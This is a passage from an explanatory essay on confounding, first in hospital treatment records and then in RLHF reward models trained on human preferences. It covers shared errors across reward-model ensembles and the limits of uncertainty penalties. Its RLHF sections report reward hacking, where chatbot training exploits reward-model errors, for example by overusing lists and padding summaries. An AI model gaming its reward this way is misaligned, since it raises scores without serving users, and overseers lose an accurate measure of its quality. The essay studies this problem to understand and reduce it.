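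Negative controls also offer a simpler check for confounding. The treatment can't have changed a rating that the nurse made before it began. Yet 68% of the patients on A have a rating of "mild", compared with 32% of those on B, so the doctors were responding to severity or to something related to it. At the coin-tossing hospital, the two shares would be equal. The gap doesn't show how wrong the recovery rates are, and it could be harmless if the rating had no bearing on recovery. Equal shares wouldn't rule out confounding either, because doctors may respond to a hidden factor that the rating doesn't reflect.

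If a rota decides which doctor treats each patient, differences between doctors provide another check. If A looks better in the records but the patients of doctors who favour A recover less often than their colleagues' patients, this suggests that the records are confounded. The check uses the doctor as an instrumental variable, so it fails if the doctors who favour A are also less skilled in other ways.

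Differences between hospitals can also be informative. Suppose doctors' habits and treatment effects at several hospitals are the same as in the treatment example, but the share of mild cases differs from one hospital to the next.

| Mild cases (unrecorded) | Patients who get A | Recorded recovery on A |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 62% | 75% |

The more a hospital uses A, the better A appears to work there, because hidden severity affects both treatment choice and outcomes. Karlsson and Krijthe test for this by fitting a model of treatment choice and a model of outcomes at each hospital, then checking whether the two models' parameters are related across hospitals. Without confounding, the parameters should be unrelated, provided that whatever makes hospitals choose treatments differently is independent of whatever makes their outcomes differ. An earlier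 version of the idea, in *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022), used conditional independence tests, which lose power as the number of recorded variables grows. The newer test avoids them, requires no trial, and allows the treatments to work better at some hospitals than at others.

The independence assumption could easily fail. If A works better at some hospitals, and doctors there notice and use it more, the same pattern appears without a hidden confounder. Karlsson and Krijthe point out that a positive result shows only that at least one condition is false, and the false one might be the assumed form of the models. A negative result means little if the hospitals hardly differ, because the test relies on variation between them. The test also needs many hospitals, because each contributes only one pair of fitted models. The vasopressin study's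 external records cover 227 hospitals, but with an average of only 45 patients each. This limits the models, which must have fewer parameters than the smallest hospital has patients.

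## Do reward models trained on human preferences have the same problem?

Chatbot developers also learn from a fixed record of people's choices. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a *reward model* learns to give preferred answers higher scores. For a prompt x and answers y and y′, the usual assumption is

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

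where r is the score. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Training can try any answer on the reward model but can't ask people about it, so this is a case of offline learning. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the scores without improving the answers.

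### When users' aims shape their prompts

What a user wants can influence both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want detail and prefer a detailed answer to a cautious one 90% of the time. The other half want caution and prefer the detailed answer 20% of the time. Neither group's preference depends on the topic, but users who want detail mostly ask everyday questions, while users who want caution mostly ask about risky subjects such as drug doses. Let ρ be the share of everyday prompts that come from users who want detail, and also the share of risky prompts that come from users who want caution.

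| ρ | Detailed answer preferred, everyday prompts | Detailed answer preferred, risky prompts | Risky comparisons by users who want detail, out of 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 55% | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 69% | 41% | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 83% | 27% | 500 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 20% | 0 |

At ρ = 0.5, a reward model correctly learns that the topic makes no difference. At ρ = 0.9, it learns that people want cautious answers to risky questions. If a hospital then gives the chatbot to staff who ask risky questions and want detail, nine times out of ten they will prefer the detailed answer that the chatbot avoids. With enough comparisons, every reward model in an ensemble learns the same 27% probability that people prefer the detailed answer to a risky question, so measuring disagreement between the models won't reveal the error.

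Recording each user's aim would help, but the most informative comparisons become scarcer as ρ rises. At ρ = 1, nobody in the data who wants detail has asked a risky question, so we can't tell from the records whether the topic or the aim drives the preference. Asking people for their reasons is one way to learn more about their aims. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) reports that stated reasons raised reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times under distribution shift. But that method targets misleading features of the behaviour people are judging, not differences between users.

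In the hospital records, the doctors' hidden knowledge influenced which treatment a patient got. But in a typical preference comparison, a language model writes both answers from the prompt alone, and the same person judges both. The user's aim can affect the answers only through the prompt, and a user who is generous to every answer doesn't favour either one. The figure of 27% is therefore correct for the people who wrote the risky prompts, but it becomes wrong when other people start writing them.

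Some other kinds of feedback are closer to the treatment example. Suppose users choose one of two assistants and rate only that one, and demanding users mostly choose the better assistant. With demanding users in place of severe cases and the same numbers, the better assistant gets a 50% approval rate and the worse one gets 70%. Long conversations can cause a similar problem if each one continues with the answer the user preferred, because the earlier answers in the record then depend on that user's aims.

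Who does the labelling also matters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary users, who may know more about the topics they ask about than hired annotators. The method estimates how attentive each user is and keeps only the attentive users' labels. This removes careless choices, but users' aims are still linked to their prompts. Hired labellers who compare responses to other people's prompts would break that link, but they may not want what the person asking wanted.

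### Ensembles that share their errors

Most of the evidence concerns errors that reward models share, whatever the cause. In an early study, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per size. These models were about equally accurate on new data like their training data. But on both tasks that used human preferences, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

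Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when the members had different pretraining. The team used ensembles and single models to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model then compared the picks with the original language model's summaries. It scored the picks higher 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

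But reward hacking continued. After training for helpfulness with an ensemble, about half the chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Training on each of the reward models in the ensemble separately produced similar changes, so the models disagreed too little for the ensemble to prevent them.

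Evaluation can miss the same errors. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they instead used a language model not trained on those comparisons as the evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps when reward models share errors. Suppose each of J reward models has an error made up of a part c that they all share and an independent part u of its own. Then

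$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Adding models reduces only the independent part of the error. No calculation from the scores, including their disagreement, can recover the shared part, because every score stays the same if we add some amount h to an answer's true quality and subtract h from every model's error. As with the two hospitals, we can't tell from the scores whether long answers really are better or every model overrates them.

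Searching for high scores favours overrated answers, much as the greedy learner favoured lucky treatments. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a program picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. The proof assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5 and K is 32, the bound is 2.63 for one model, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for infinitely many.

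Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four real reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate is uncertain because they measured errors against another learned model. Random errors in that model look like errors shared by all four, which understates the ensemble's diversity. But if it shares the four models' biases, those biases cancel out of the measured errors, which overstates the ensemble's diversity.

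The results in *CARE* (2026) seem more encouraging, since its method recovers quality from several language models' scores without any correct labels. The method represents true quality and the influences that the judge models share as separate hidden factors. *CARE* calls these influences confounders, although they affect several judges' scores rather than an action and its outcome. The results are consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof, which allows for recovery under additional structural assumptions. *CARE* makes such assumptions, for example that quality is the dominant pattern in the scores. That assumption would be false if a shared preference for long answers affected the judges' scores more than quality did.

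### What uncertainty penalties add

Many methods lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

The average is over the ensemble's scores r, and a smaller β means more pessimism. The formula approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero and the ordinary average as β grows. For normally distributed scores, it equals the average minus the usual uncertainty penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues connect the formula to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning.

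Suppose ten reward models score two bad answers that should each get −1. Eight of the models overrate the first answer, and all ten overrate the second.

| Rule | Eight scores of 1, two of −1 | Ten scores of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 1 |
| Average minus variance penalty, β = 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 1 |

Every rule except the plain average lowers the first answer's score, but none lowers the second's. When all the scores are equal, the formula returns that score for any β. Hahami and colleagues make the general point that the adjusted reward is only as informative as the distribution of scores it is computed from.

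Better uncertainty estimates would help with limited data, but no method is clearly the best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods (two kinds of ensemble, dropout and a Bayesian method) on reward models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their ranking depended on the dataset and the model. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and two of the methods did much better when they started from a model already tuned to predict preferences. The study didn't test whether better estimates reduce reward hacking. It also measured calibration against benchmark labels, so it would not detect a bias that those labels share with the training data.

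Afrin and Shihab did compare penalties with simple averaging, on 120 school-level maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct for 44 of the problems. Averaging five reward models' scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and subtracting an uncertainty penalty did so for 13. Using only the reward model that had looked best beforehand did so for 9. One extra problem is no evidence that the penalty helps, but with so few correct answers, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

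In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single model. They copy parts of a network, let the copies specialise during training, then merge them. During chatbot training, the best merged models generally scored higher than ensembles that used the average score, the lowest score or an uncertainty penalty. Some reward hacking remained. The comparison could also miss biases from the preference data, because the larger reward model that measured success had learned from the same data. The reward models were also weak. On one helpfulness test with two options, the ordinary model was right 44.6% of the time, the three ensembles about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%.

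A penalty can also depend on how unusual an answer is, instead of on how much reward models disagree about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are far from those the language model produced before RLHF. The penalty has nearly the same form as the one Jin and colleagues use for linear problems. It could penalise a sudden rise in lists even if every reward model scores lists highly. It would not help with the risky prompts at ρ = 0.9, because cautious answers to them are common in the data.

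### What causes the shared errors?

These studies show that reward models share errors and that measuring disagreement between the models can miss those errors. The claim that users' aims cause any of them is an inference, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that at least some have other causes. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there is no obvious preference for lists in the labels. The team attributes the error to the reward models all extrapolating in the same wrong way to answers unlike their training data. But preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so in that case training may have exaggerated a real pattern in the labels.

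A third task rewarded factual accuracy. Its reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text supports another, not from users' preferences. Training with these reward models produced short summaries with fewer numbers, so they still shared an error, and users' aims can't explain it.

The people who label the data could also cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid raters' state and working conditions could systematically shift their choices, and calls this a plausible and testable source of bias. If tired raters favour answers that are easy to skim, every reward model trained on their labels will learn to score those answers higher.

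*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining is a cause. The team used ten reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The team found the same difference in the language models before any preference training.

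They then trained new reward models on both, with identical comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed with more comparisons, and closing most of it seemed to require about 100,000. Even then, a gap remained between models built on Qwen and the others. Another team's reward models, trained in a way that preserves more of the original language model, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. If all the members of an ensemble were built on one base model, they would share its leanings, but members built on different base models would at least disagree about them.

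The possible causes should respond differently to changes in the data and models:

| Cause of the shared error | Do different base models disagree? | Do more comparisons of the same kind help? | Does assigning prompts to labellers at random help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pretraining | Often | Usually | No |
| Biases common to all labellers | No | No | No |
| Users' aims linked to their prompts | No | No | Yes |

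To isolate confounding, an experiment would have to break the link between aims and prompts and keep everything else the same. Researchers could ask a group of users to write prompts and have a language model write two answers to each. Each user would first judge the answers to their own prompts. They would then judge the answers to an equal number of prompts drawn at random from the whole group's, marking the answer they would want if they had asked. The researchers would train one ensemble on each set of labels, starting from the same base models. The labellers, prompts, answers and pretraining would be the same for both. If the ensemble trained on users' judgements of their own prompts did worse at predicting new judgements on randomly assigned prompts, the link between aims and prompts would be the likely reason. People may judge answers to their own questions more carefully than answers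 to other people's, so the researchers would need to check for that.

The labels alone could reveal the link. In the example with ρ = 0.9, users would prefer the detailed answer in 27% of comparisons on their own risky prompts and 55% on randomly assigned ones. About 48 independent comparisons of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ensembles would still be needed to test whether disagreement is any higher where the link has caused errors in the reward models.
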